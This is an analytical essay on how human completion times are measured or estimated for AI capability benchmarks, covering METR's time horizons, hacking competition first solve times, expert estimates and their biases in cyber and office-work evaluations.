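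Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues, meaning requests for fixes or improvements, from an internal code repository and split one of them in two. The staff who maintain the code had already resolved them in the course of their work. Outside contractors then attempted them, and so did three AI models. Maintainers graded the solutions as they would a colleague's work: 1 for code that they could accept as it stood, 0.75 for minor flaws, 0.25 for code that needed changes first, and 0 for a fundamentally wrong approach. Four issues have times for both groups:

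| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Ratio of times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 16 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | about 6 |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (on a slight variant) | 1 | 14 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 19 |

The researchers summarise this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times longer. Either set of times could serve as the time ratings for these issues, but they lead to very different predictions about the models. The next table gives these predictions, averaged over the four issues, using METR's formula with its average slope of 0.6 and the horizon that Kwa and colleagues report for each model.

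| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted from maintainers' times | Predicted from contractors' times | Average score achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 56% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 29 minutes | 76% | 28% | 36% |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 80% | 33% | 43% |

The achieved scores include partial credit, so they aren't strictly success rates, but they are much closer to the predictions based on contractors' times. Kwa and colleagues reached the same conclusion by comparing the models' results with their success rates on other tasks of similar length. They suggest that a time horizon corresponds better to the work of someone new to a project than to that of someone who knows it well.

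The evidence is thin. It covers four issues with one contractor time for each, and the maintainers wouldn't have accepted one contractor's code without changes. The contractors and the models struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools, and one had to ask what DVC was (a program for tracking data files). The models had that knowledge but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. Issue 11 only required simple comments in ten files, yet no model fully succeeded in about 30 attempts. Contractors' times may have predicted the models' average well partly by luck, and the match may not hold for other kinds of work.

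For dangerous capabilities, the right reference population depends on who the attacker would be. An outsider who breaks into a company's network has to work out how it fits together, much as the contractors did. An employee sabotaging a system they maintain is in the position of METR's staff. An evaluator who used contractors' times to rate such sabotage could rate a job that takes the insider five minutes as taking an hour and a half.

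### Disputes over pay, skill and sample size

Witkin objects that METR paid testers by the hour while measuring how long they took, which gave them a reason to work slowly. METR also offered a speed bonus, but he thinks it didn't solve this problem because only the fastest tester on each task received it.

Suppose a tester earns $100 an hour on a task that takes four hours on average, with a $200 bonus for succeeding and another $400 for being the fastest. If the tester has no other work lined up, finishing an hour sooner loses $100 in wages, so it pays only if it raises the chance of being fastest by more than 25 percentage points. Witkin is right that the scheme often rewards slowness in such cases. But a tester who can move on to another METR task loses no hourly pay by finishing early. Kwa and colleagues report that people quit to reach more profitable tasks, which suggests that many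 testers were in that position. Quitting also lowers the difficulty ratings, because it removes attempts that would have been slow.

Witkin's second objection is that the testers lacked the expertise of people who do such work professionally, so their times are too long. He cites METR's results, including the comparison with maintainers and a review of 50 recordings. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, testers often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the recordings, they spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port.

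METR did not comment on the essay before publication, but it concedes much of this elsewhere. On its results page, METR states that its ratings probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because the testers had much less context than someone doing the equivalent job. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. In METR's note on the limitations of time horizons, one of the study's lead authors adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. Kwa and colleagues, however, thought their testers were probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the ratings too short for average engineers. These statements settle what the ratings mean, but they also make "the time humans take" a poor description of them.

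METR's testers also weren't a random sample of any profession. Witkin quotes METR's statement that it found them primarily through its employees' professional network. The pool wasn't limited to acquaintances, though, because the advertisement was open to anyone who did well on a sample task, whatever their credentials.

The sample was also small. Witkin quotes figures showing that 140 people made 563 attempts on the full HCAST collection, or about four each. He estimates that tasks in the time-horizon study averaged around three successful baselines. Excluding the 21 tasks with no successful baseline raises the average to nearly four, but easy tasks probably had more and hard tasks fewer. *How to game the METR plot*, another critique, points out that METR's data contained only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range that the leading models reached in 2025. Witkin also notes that METR's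 confidence intervals don't cover errors in the human times. METR calculates them by resampling the tasks and the models' attempts while keeping the time ratings fixed.

METR mainly replies that such errors hardly affect the trend. Kwa and colleagues multiplied every rating by random noise of the size they saw in the baselines. They also used only the best or only the worst time for each task. Their results changed little across these and other variations. In its note, METR argues that even errors that grow with task length would matter little, because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000.

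Arithmetic supports this for the long-run trend. A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings. If the longest ratings were three times too long relative to the shortest, with the error growing evenly in between, correcting it would remove 1.6 of those doublings and lengthen a seven-month doubling time to about eight months. The defence is much weaker for recent progress. If the same threefold error built up between 15-minute and 4-hour tasks, it would account for 1.6 of only 4 doublings. The note acknowledges a version of this problem, which Tom Cunningham of METR had raised: most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

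A dangerous-capability evaluation is usually meant to determine whether a particular model can do a particular kind of harmful work now, and a robust trend doesn't help much with that. The evaluator needs the ratings themselves to be right, and METR claims much less precision for them. In the note, METR estimates that different reasonable conventions for the human times could change a horizon by more than a factor of 1.25. For example, using ordinary means instead of geometric means would raise the average rating by about 25%.

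### The cost of timing long tasks

Timed baselines are most informative for self-contained tasks that take roughly 15 minutes to a few hours. On shorter tasks, reading the instructions takes up much of the measured time. Within this range, several people can finish each task at a reasonable cost, and their times directly measure how much work it takes a competent person who is new to the problem. Rein told Filan that for longer tasks, METR needs people with more specialised expertise, who charge more and fail more often.

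The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has the same difficulty with its cyber tasks. Its "narrow" suite consists of self-contained problems that require finding and exploiting a weakness, using skills such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and attacking websites. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The longest task is 12 hours, and the six tasks of 8 hours or more have only a few baselines between them.

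AISI acknowledges that other experts might have been faster or slower than the ones it timed, but considers baselines more objective than the alternatives. The gap at the top of the suite matters because the strongest models had solved nearly all of the six longest tasks by May 2026. Timing those tasks better would improve their difficulty ratings, but only longer tasks could show where the models start to fail.

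METR's spending gives an idea of what longer tasks would cost. At $50 to $100 an hour, 2,529 hours of baselines cost $126,000 to $253,000 before bonuses. Consistent with this estimate, one of the study's authors, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, wrote that METR had spent over $150,000 on baselining. He added that the team had made as few tasks as it could while keeping acceptable error bars, and that he wished every task had a baseline.

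If half of all attempts succeed, an evaluator needs about ten attempts to get completion times from five successful ones. If every tester is paid $100 an hour and works the full length of the task, ten attempts cost $40,000 for a 40-hour task and $167,000 for one that takes a working month of 167 hours. Timing that one month-long task would cost about as much as METR had reported spending on all its baselines.

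## What hacking competition records show

Hacking competitions provide records of human attempts that evaluators don't have to pay for. A large competition attracts thousands of teams competing for prizes and reputation, and the organisers often publish how many teams solved each task and when. Evaluators who reuse the tasks can use these records too, even for tasks that take a day. But organisers keep the records to rank teams, and converting them into time ratings requires assumptions that can change a rating severalfold.

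### Cybench and first solve times

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 CTF tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Sixteen of the tasks involve cryptography, and most of the others involve reverse engineering, forensics or attacking websites. The paper rates each task's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest team took to solve it. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes, a factor of 747, and are spaced fairly evenly on a log scale.

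Competitions usually use points to indicate difficulty, but organisers often set these before anyone has attempted the tasks. Zhang and colleagues preferred first solve times because they reflect what teams did. Teams also have a reason to hurry, since the first to solve a task often earns extra points or a prize. Difficulty labels mean different things in different competitions. The researchers judged that one task with the top difficulty label in a university-level collection was comparable to a Cybench task with a first solve time of 45 minutes.

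The four competitions left different records, so the researchers had to derive the times in different ways:

| Competition | Tasks | Teams | Start of the clock | Evidence of the first solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackTheBox | 17 | 4,493 | Start of the event | Earliest time among the eight teams that solved everything |
| SekaiCTF | 12 | 981 | Release of the task | Automatic announcement |
| Glacier | 9 | 831 | Start of the event | Automatic announcement |
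| HKCert | 2 | Over 500 | Start of the event for one task, assumed release time for the other | Manual announcement |

Some of the HackTheBox times may be longer than the true first solve times, because a team outside the eight could have solved the task first.

The solve time recorded for the HKCert task "MOTP" (multiple one-time password) depends heavily on an assumption about when the task was released. The solver must log in to a website with a username, a password and three one-time codes. Zhang and colleagues explain that the site's own files reveal the username and password, and that a programming error makes the site accept the logical value "true" in place of a code. The organisers announced 4 hours 52 minutes into the event that four teams had solved the task. They had released the tasks in waves, the second at hour 4, without saying which tasks each wave contained. Because the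 competition classed MOTP as easy, the researchers assumed that it came out in the second wave and recorded a solve time of 52 minutes.

If MOTP was available from the start, its first solve time was up to 4 hours 52 minutes, 5.6 times as long. The researchers' assumption is reasonable, but it relies on the kind of difficulty label that first solve times were meant to replace. The announcement named four teams at once, so the fastest had probably finished somewhat earlier.

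The choice of assumption affected how the AI results looked. The eight models in the 2024 study, all long superseded, solved no task with a first solve time above 11 minutes when they worked unguided. GPT-4o solved MOTP when it was given questions that led it through the steps. The researchers therefore listed 52 minutes as the longest first solve time of any task it had solved. Under the other assumption, that figure would have been nearly five hours.

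### The fastest of many

A first solve time, even if recorded perfectly, is the fastest time among everyone who tried rather than a typical time. It gets shorter as more people try.

Suppose that people's times on a task are independent and lognormal, with a median of 10 hours and a standard deviation of 1 in the natural log of time. Each standard deviation is a factor of e, or about 2.7. If five people work until they solve the task, the log of the fastest time is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so the typical fastest time is 10 hours divided by e^1.16, or 3.1 hours. With 500 people, the log of the fastest time is on average 3.04 standard deviations below the mean, and the typical fastest time is 29 minutes.

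| People who solve the task | Standard deviations below the middle | Typical fastest time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 hours |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.1 hours |
| 50 | 2.25 | 63 minutes |
| 500 | 3.04 | 29 minutes |

The task is equally hard in every row. First solve times from competitions with 831 and 4,493 teams are therefore not strictly comparable, even if the teams are equally skilled.

Differences in turnout between tasks in a competition can also widen the range of first solve times. If 500 people work on an easy task with a median solve time of 1 hour, the fastest typically needs about 3 minutes. If only five people work on a harder task with a median of 10 hours, the fastest typically needs about 3.1 hours. The harder task takes a typical person ten times as long, but its first solve time is about 65 times as long. Differences in turnout may explain part of the 747-fold range in Cybench's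 first solve times.

An evaluator could try to estimate the median solve time from the first solve time. A first solve time of 11 minutes among 500 solvers implies a median of 3.8 hours if the standard deviation of log solve times is 1, but only 50 minutes if it is 0.5. The evaluator would therefore need to know how much people's solve times vary, as well as how many people worked on the task.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity* (2026) provides a little evidence about the variation, giving the means and standard deviations of people's solve times on five CTF challenges. If the times are lognormal, the log standard deviation is between 0.8 and 1.0 for four of the challenges and about 0.5 for the fifth, so a value of 1 is realistic, if slightly high. But these figures come from small groups and are weak evidence about the fastest person in 500. Real solve times also have a minimum,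 because even an expert who recognises the trick at once has to read the files and write the exploit.

### Teamwork, task order and the clock

Competition times show how long a team took, regardless of how many people were working. Three people who solve a task together in two hours may have put in six hours of work. Teams also divide the tasks among their members, so the same amount of work can produce very different records.

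When solve times are measured from the start of the event, a task that would take one person two hours can appear to take anywhere from one hour to six. Suppose there are three such tasks. Someone who competes alone and does them in sequence solves them at hours 2, 4 and 6. Three teammates who each take one task solve them all at hour 2. If two teammates share a task and halve the time, they solve it at hour 1.

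Recorded times are too long when teams work on tasks one after another, and too short when teammates work on a task together. First solve times partly avoid the first problem because, with hundreds of teams, at least one will probably start each task as soon as it comes out. That is less likely with only eight teams, as in the record for the HackTheBox tasks in Cybench. The longest times may also include sleep.

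On challenge platforms, where people work at their own pace, elapsed time can be much longer than working time. *AIRTBench* (2025), a set of tasks that tests AI models' ability to attack AI systems, includes one challenge that 82% of human participants solved, in 41.6 hours on average. For two others, the average was over 2,000 hours. That is about a year of full-time work, so it is much more likely that people left these challenges and came back weeks later. AI models solved the 41.6-hour challenge in about a minute, but the comparison probably exaggerates their speed advantage.

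### Palisade's competition study

An organiser can time teams more accurately than with an event-wide clock if its website logs when each team opens a task. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI's hacking abilities, used such data from Cyber Apocalypse, a competition that Hack The Box ran in March 2025. Petrov and Volkov (2025) report in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* that 8,129 human teams with 18,369 players registered for the competition's 62 challenges, and that 3,994 teams solved at least one.

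More than half of the registered teams therefore solved nothing, and many of them may never have tried. As in Olovsson and Jonsson's student experiment, any success rate depends on who counts as having tried. The best AI agent came 859th, roughly in the top 10% of registered teams or the top 21% of those with at least one solve.

Petrov and Volkov measured human time using Hack The Box's method, which counts from when a team first downloads a challenge's files or starts its server until the team submits the flag. This excludes the time before a team opens the task but includes breaks, and if a team downloads everything at the start, the timing for every challenge begins at once. The times come only from teams that found the flag, so they leave out failures, as METR's ratings do.

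Petrov and Volkov then applied METR's time-horizon method and concluded that AI could solve challenges that take a median participant about an hour. The chart behind this estimate uses the top 1% of human teams as its reference population. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* gives the figure on the chart as 1.3 hours. "Median participant" and "top 1%" seem incompatible as descriptions of the same result, and the difference matters because a task that takes an elite team an hour could take an average one much longer.

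The researchers checked this by repeating the calculation with larger and smaller shares of the leading teams. The estimates kept the same order of magnitude, though they could still differ by a factor of several. Some stability is to be expected, because nearly all the teams with a recorded time on a hard challenge are strong, so including more teams adds few new times.

Top competitors may also be a poor stand-in for working professionals. At a smaller competition earlier that month, the best human teams matched the AI agents' speed. When Petrov and Volkov asked how, the players credited years of competing and familiarity with the standard techniques for such puzzles. A penetration tester who never enters competitions may be just as skilled but slower at this format.

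The estimate of about an hour applies to a few AI agents in the spring of 2025, and it may have been too low even for the models of that time. Two AI teams entered four agents in total. The best agent solved 20 of the 62 challenges, while Palisade's three solved between two and five each. Palisade had not designed its agents to interact with external machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. Many of their failures are therefore weak evidence of how hard the challenges were.

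### Peters's six-minute horizon

A few months later, Sean Peters (2025) estimated a far shorter horizon in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*. Peters, a software engineer who funded the work himself, applied METR's method to 552 tasks from five sets, with time ratings from half a second to 25 hours. Only the 40 Cybench tasks had recorded competition times. He estimated times for another 150 CTF tasks with AI assistance, using Cybench tasks as reference points, so any bias in first solve times could carry over to these estimates.

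Peters had hoped to use real records throughout by collecting submission times from competition websites. Most of the old pages were missing or inaccessible, which suggests that solve times published during an event may not stay public for long. The researchers behind the CTF datasets did not reply to him.

Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% time horizon of 6 minutes, and that horizons doubled about every five months. METR's horizon for software tasks was about ten times longer. He thought the gap might be partly real, because a hacker often gets little feedback and one wrong step can ruin an attack. But he also suspected that his human times explained some of it, since elite competition teams are probably much faster than the professionals METR hired.

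A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that a first solve time is the fastest in a group, not the time an expert would typically need. Peters agreed and wrote that these times could be "a significant contributor" to the low horizon, because they had been his main anchor for the other CTF estimates.

Such a bias could be large enough to explain the whole gap. In the lognormal example, the fastest of 50 people is 9.5 times as fast as the median, and if every time rating were ten times too short, a true horizon of 60 minutes would appear as 6 minutes. But it may not explain the whole gap, because the bias wasn't uniform. Peters's shorter tasks involved typing commands and did not rely on first solve times. He also gave each model a single attempt per task, with at most 25 actions on the Cybench tasks, which probably lowered the models' scores.

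Palisade's 78 minutes is 13 times Peters's 6 minutes, although both figures describe hacking by AI in the first half of 2025. Part of the difference comes from the human times, since Palisade used a median among strong teams and Peters used first solves. The AI agents also differed, as the developers of the best agent at Cyber Apocalypse had spent about 500 hours on its software, whereas Peters ran every model in the same basic setup. The available data can't separate these causes. As with METR's ratings, a constant error in the human times would distort the horizon but not the doubling time.

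Both sets of model results are now out of date. Peters's follow-up that November, *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), cited Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 82% of a subset of Cybench on the first attempt. Peters noted that all his data on longer tasks had come from competitions. He planned to pay a security expert for time estimates and compare them with first solve times where those existed. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a 2026 study by Lyptus Research put the horizon of the leading models at roughly three hours. Liu and colleagues have tried to predict the human times of Cybench tasks from the results of AI models.

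### Competitors who use AI

Tasks from newer competitions are unlikely to be in the models' training data. Peters thought it nearly certain that many of his older tasks were, and Zhang and colleagues chose recent competitions to reduce this risk. But recent human records are flawed in a new way because many competitors now work with AI.

Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that AI agents appeared on 17 of the top 25 teams at a Hack The Box competition in 2026. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* states that elite teams with AI assistance finished challenges three to four times faster in a November 2025 event. At that rate, a task that takes an unaided elite team two hours would have a first solve time of 30 to 40 minutes.

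First solve times are especially vulnerable to AI assistance because a single assisted team can set the record. As assistance improves, the same task would get a shorter time rating each year, and a model with unchanged abilities would seem to have a shorter horizon. Organisers could prevent this by recording which teams use AI and publishing separate times for those that don't. Without that information, an evaluator has to choose between older tasks that models may have seen in training and newer ones whose human times may partly reflect AI assistance.

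## Expert estimates made without attempting the task

When paid testers cost too much and competition records are missing or unreliable, evaluators ask experts to estimate how long a task would take. Kwa and colleagues used estimates for 21 of their 169 tasks, and AISI used them for most of its narrow cyber suite. Long tasks matter most for judging the strongest models, but they are the least likely to have measured completion times.

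Expert estimates cost far less than paid attempts. At $100 an hour, ten attempts at a 40-hour task cost about $40,000, whereas five experts who each spend an hour reading the task and its solution cost $500. Estimates also don't require anyone to finish the task, so experts can still rate a task at 30 hours when most testers can't complete it in eight.

Besides the expense, timing people is hard because few professionals can write an exploit for a particular kind of memory fault, and those who can may no longer want to work without AI. The LessWrong post *Cyborg evals* quotes a February 2026 update from METR in which 30% to 50% of surveyed software developers reported holding back some tasks from a study because they didn't want to do them without AI. Penetration testers asked to spend a week on a network unassisted may well feel the same.

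### How experts produce an estimate

Experts can't estimate how long a task would take until the evaluator describes the person doing it. In METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers, one issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The description therefore has to cover the solver's profession, their familiarity with the system, and the tools they may use, including AI. The evaluator should also specify whether the time includes reading the instructions. For the estimates to be comparable with METR's timed ratings, the imagined solver should resemble METR's testers, who are skilled professionals new to the project.

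The evaluator then decides whether to show the experts only the task, or also a written solution or a transcript of a successful attempt. Each expert gives an estimate before hearing anyone else's, since people tend to adjust towards the first number they hear.

Suppose five experts estimate 2, 3, 3, 5 and 20 hours. The ordinary mean is 6.6 hours, the geometric mean 4.5 and the median 3. Before choosing among these, the evaluator should find out why one expert said 20. Perhaps that expert assumed the solver had no decompiler, a tool that turns a compiled program back into something like source code. If the rules allow one and the expert changes the estimate to 4 hours, the geometric mean falls to 3.2. If the expert has instead noticed a difficulty the others missed, the others should raise their estimates.

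The Delphi method is a formal version of this procedure, in which experts estimate separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) applies it to nine models of AI-enabled cyberattacks, but the experts estimated components of risk rather than task times. Agreement afterward is weak evidence of accuracy, because discussion can lead experts to agree on a wrong number.

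Experts can also estimate how many people would fail. For a task like the encryption example, an evaluator could ask an expert how many of 20 professionals would finish within eight hours, and how long the ones who finished would take.

### How knowing the solution distorts the estimate

A written solution contains only the steps that worked, while a tester also spends time on ideas that don't. Someone who has read the solution can easily underestimate that time because the right idea now looks obvious, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias.

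A hypothetical website has six places where a weakness might be, but only one of them is vulnerable. The solution takes an hour to carry out: 20 minutes to confirm the weakness, 10 to write the exploit and 30 to extract the flag. Ruling out a wrong place takes 45 minutes. A solver who checks the places in random order will try 2.5 wrong ones on average, which adds almost two hours. The expected time is about 2 hours 50 minutes, nearly three times an estimate based on the solution alone.

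Hiding the solution from experts causes a different problem, because those who don't see the trick have to guess whether they would find it. They may mistake a flawed encryption scheme for a sound one and judge the task impossible, or mistake a hard puzzle for a familiar easy one. A transcript of an attempt helps because it includes dead ends, but if the attempt was made by an AI model, a person might waste time on different ones.

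One remedy is to ask experts for an estimate and then for the approaches they would try, before showing them the solution and asking for a second estimate. A large drop from the first estimate to the second suggests that much of the difficulty lies in finding the idea, though neither estimate is necessarily better.

For long attacks, experts can estimate the time for each step and add up the results. AISI seems to have used this method to estimate that a human expert would need 14 hours to take over a simulated corporate network, an attack with 32 steps. The best run by any model up to February 2026 completed 22 steps, which account for about 6 of those hours. The completed steps therefore averaged 16 minutes of expert time and the remaining ten averaged 48, so the model looks closer to finishing when progress is measured by steps (69%) than by expert time (43%).

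Adding up estimates for separate steps cancels some of the random error. If the estimates for 32 equal steps are each typically wrong by 50%, independently and in either direction, the total is typically wrong by only about 9%. Errors that the estimates share don't cancel. If the experts forget the dead ends at every step and underestimate each one by 30%, the total is also 30% too low.

TechRadar's *Mythos enters the chat* gives 20 hours, not 14, for what appears to be the same 32-step AISI network simulation. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. That result could be reported as 14 or 20 hours of expert work, depending on which estimate is used.

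### The Lyptus Research study

Lyptus Research's 2026 study of hacking horizons extended earlier work in which Peters had found a six-minute horizon. For the extension, Peters and Jack Payne planned to run each model three to five times per task and to add two sets of tasks built on real vulnerabilities, CVE-Bench and CyberGym.

Lyptus advertised for security professionals in *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offering short-term paid work on tasks matched to each person's skills and asking for "real-world time data". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Cybersecurity Tasks*, Miller's (2026) conference talk on his work with Peters and Payne, describes a human baseline study in which both people and models attempted tasks of increasing length. Ten professionals took part in the finished study, which covers 291 tasks. The newsletter *Import AI 452* describes the result as completion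 transcripts together with time estimates that the ten professionals calibrated.

The ratings therefore drew on judgement as well as timed work, and the horizons don't imply that professionals completed all 291 tasks while being timed. That would have taken the ten professionals a long time. If the tasks took two hours on average and half the attempts failed, getting one successful time per task would have required about 1,160 hours, or 116 hours from each person. The Decoder's account of the results doesn't separate timed ratings from estimated ones.

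According to The Decoder, the horizon doubled every 9.8 months from 2019 and every 5.7 months from 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released in February 2026, reached a horizon of about three hours with a budget of two million tokens per attempt. Other models have since overtaken them.

The three-hour horizon is about 30 times Peters's six-minute figure for the best models of mid-2025, some eight months earlier. At one doubling every 5.7 months, better models would have raised that figure to just 16 minutes. Most of the jump must therefore come from changes in measurement, such as new human times, different tasks, repeated runs and larger budgets. Extending the new trend back to mid-2025 gives a horizon of a little over an hour, close to Palisade's estimate from Cyber Apocalypse. That agreement is mildly reassuring, although Palisade's human times came from competition teams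 and Lyptus's from professionals.

An unsigned summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, gives the range of human times for each of the seven task sets. The figures are second-hand, but they suggest where the ratings are weakest.

| Set | Work required | Range of human times |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | Short terminal commands | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash | Turning plain English into commands | 9.5 seconds to 18 minutes |
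| InterCode-CTF | Challenges from the PicoCTF competition | 4.5 to 41 minutes |
| NYU-CTF | Challenges from the CSAW competition | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| Cybench | Professional-level CTF tasks | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |
| CVE-Bench | Reproducing known vulnerabilities | 2.4 to 4.6 hours |
| CyberGym | Triggering memory faults in real software | 2.8 to 6.5 hours |

The estimated Cybench times span a factor of 10, whereas the first solve times of the full set of 40 tasks span a factor of 747. The low end makes sense, since a task that the fastest team solved in 2 minutes could easily take a typical professional 37 minutes. The high end is harder to explain, because one task took the fastest team nearly 25 hours, and a typical professional should need more than the estimated six. Breaks and sleep may have lengthened the competition time, or the summary's ranges may leave out extreme tasks.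 People may also be reluctant to give a very long estimate for a task they haven't done.

Such reluctance would distort the trend as well as the horizon. Suppose experts' estimates range only from 1 to 4 hours for tasks that actually take from 30 minutes to 16 hours. A model family that progressed through the actual range in 20 months would have doubled its horizon five times, or once every 4 months. The estimated times would show only two doublings, or one every 10 months.

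The study's highest figure, a 10.5-hour horizon for GPT-5.3 Codex with ten million tokens, needs particular care. It exceeds the longest human time in the table, so it depends on extending the fitted curve past the tasks. With two million tokens, the horizon was 3.1 hours. The summary also indicates that Lyptus used the larger budget only to rerun tasks the model had failed, and a second attempt helps even without extra tokens. With METR's average slope, one independent retry of every failed task would raise a 3.1-hour horizon to about 8.6 hours. The real effect of a retry is smaller, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, but some of the increase probably came from the retries rather than the larger budget.

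### A check against measured times

Evaluators can check the accuracy of expert estimates on tasks that have both an estimate and a measured time. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) includes both for 96 of its 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The professionals who wrote the tasks estimated how long each would take someone in their industry. Other experts, who had neither written nor reviewed the 96 tasks, then did them from scratch.

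The average estimate for these 96 tasks was 1.70 hours and the average measured time was 1.37, so the estimates were 0.33 hours, or 24%, too long on average. The paper instead reports an overestimate of 0.45 hours, or 33%, because it subtracts the measured 1.37 hours from 1.82, the average estimate for all 480 tasks. The experts estimated that the 96 tasks were shorter than average, so this comparison counts a difference between tasks as an error of judgement.

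An average error of 24% is small by the standards of this field. If Lyptus's ratings were too long by the same proportion, a horizon of 3.2 hours would fall to 2.6, a much smaller change than the larger token budget produced. But individual estimates can be far off even when their average is accurate. If two tasks estimated at 1 and 3 hours actually take 3 hours and 1 hour, the average is exactly right, but each estimate is wrong by a factor of three.

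The overestimates are surprising because the people who made them had also written the model answers, and hindsight bias should have made their estimates too short. One possible explanation is that office work involves less searching. A lawyer comparing two contracts knows what to do and spends most of the time doing it. Another is that the estimates were for doing the work in a real job, whereas the testers had every necessary file in front of them. Neither explanation applies to a task that is mainly a search for an unknown weakness, so an evaluator shouldn't divide hacking estimates by 1.24.

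### Estimates by language models

Liu and colleagues asked two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to estimate how long tasks take humans. They used these estimates as a comparison for their own method, which predicts the times from AI models' results. Each prompt contained the task description, background such as the name of the competition, and some reference examples of varying difficulty. The models had to give a single estimate of the minutes an expert would need, with a justification.

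On Cybench, both models ranked the tasks in roughly the right order, but their estimates were consistently longer than the first solve times. They may not have overestimated how long an expert would take, because the prompt asked about an expert and the researchers compared the answers with the fastest time among hundreds of teams. In the earlier lognormal example, the median of 50 solvers took 9.5 times as long as the fastest, so even a correct estimate of the typical time would have looked far too long. This explanation is weaker if the reference examples in the prompt used first solve times, because the models could then have adjusted their estimates to that scale.

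The results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, are harder to dismiss. Human annotators had sorted the issues into four time categories, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. The language models' estimates were close together and did not separate the longer categories well. The categories are too coarse to show much about accuracy within them, but the results suggest that the models compress the time scale, as experts may also do.

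Language models could supply as many estimates as an evaluator wants. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* includes an experiment with simulated experts for this reason, alongside its human panel. However, simulated experts that all come from one model are likely to share its mistakes, and averaging their estimates doesn't remove shared mistakes. A model might also rate a task as quick because models can do it easily, and the rating would then partly reflect the ability that the evaluation is meant to measure.

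### What a few measured times can correct

If experts' estimates are consistently too high or too low, evaluators can detect and correct this by timing a small set of tasks. They divide each estimate for those tasks by the measured time, take the geometric mean of these ratios, and divide all the other estimates by that mean. The correction is less precise when the ratios vary more. If they vary as much as METR's individual baselines do, ten timed tasks determine the shared error to within a factor of about 1.6, and 100 tasks to within about 1.2. An average overestimate of 24% on ten tasks could therefore easily be due to chance.

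If the timed tasks vary widely in length, the evaluator can also check whether the expert estimates are squeezed into too narrow a range. If they are, the ratio of estimated to measured time will tend to fall as measured time rises. Some of this pattern would appear anyway, because an unusually slow tester makes the measured time longer and the ratio smaller. Timing several testers on each task reduces this problem.

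The correction does not remove the errors in estimates for individual tasks. In a suite of several hundred tasks, these errors partly cancel out in the 50% horizon, but they also flatten the fitted curve, which tends to make the 80% horizon too short. A judgement that depends on one task, such as a complete attack on a company network, is subject to all the error that remains in that task's estimate.

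Timing some tasks also doesn't always reveal faults in the others. When Vidgen and colleagues had experts do the 96 office tasks, they found minor problems in 10% of them and could apply the fixes to the rest of the benchmark because similar tasks had similar problems. But a misconfigured server may make a single hacking task unsolvable, and an expert who reads only the intended solution will still estimate how long the task takes.

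Evaluators seldom time a random sample of tasks. The tasks they time tend to be shorter than the rest, and a task yields a completion time only if somebody succeeds. A correction to expert estimates derived from one-hour tasks may not hold for 20-hour tasks, where dead ends can take up days and fewer experts have comparable experience. To check estimates for long tasks, evaluators need at least a few people to do them.

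## Trials and expert tests in which most people fail

Some tasks yield almost no completion times even when many people attempt them. Two recent trials, one of cyberattack tasks and one of laboratory work, each had more than 150 participants, and nearly all of them failed the hardest parts. The few completion times come from an unusual minority, so an evaluator learns more from the success rate, how far everyone else got, and the differences between skill groups.

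A success rate near zero shows that a task is hard for the people who tried it, but gives only a rough idea of how hard. If two of 80 testers succeed, the 95% interval for the task's difficulty is about 3.5 units wide on the logistic scale. Adding testers of the same kind would narrow the interval slowly, and it usually helps more to add testers with greater skill.

Suppose 40 novices and 40 IT professionals attempt an easy task and a hard one. Eight novices (20%) and 24 professionals (60%) succeed at the easy task, which puts the professionals' ability 1.8 units above the novices'. Two professionals and no novices succeed at the hard task. The professionals' 5% success rate puts that task 2.9 units above their ability, and so 4.7 units above the novices'. A novice would then have a 0.9% chance of success, and all 40 would fail about 70% of the time. The novices' failures therefore add very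 little information about the hard task's difficulty, and the estimate depends mainly on the two professionals who succeeded. It also assumes that the gap between the groups is the same on both tasks, which is wrong if the hard task needs knowledge that no novice has.

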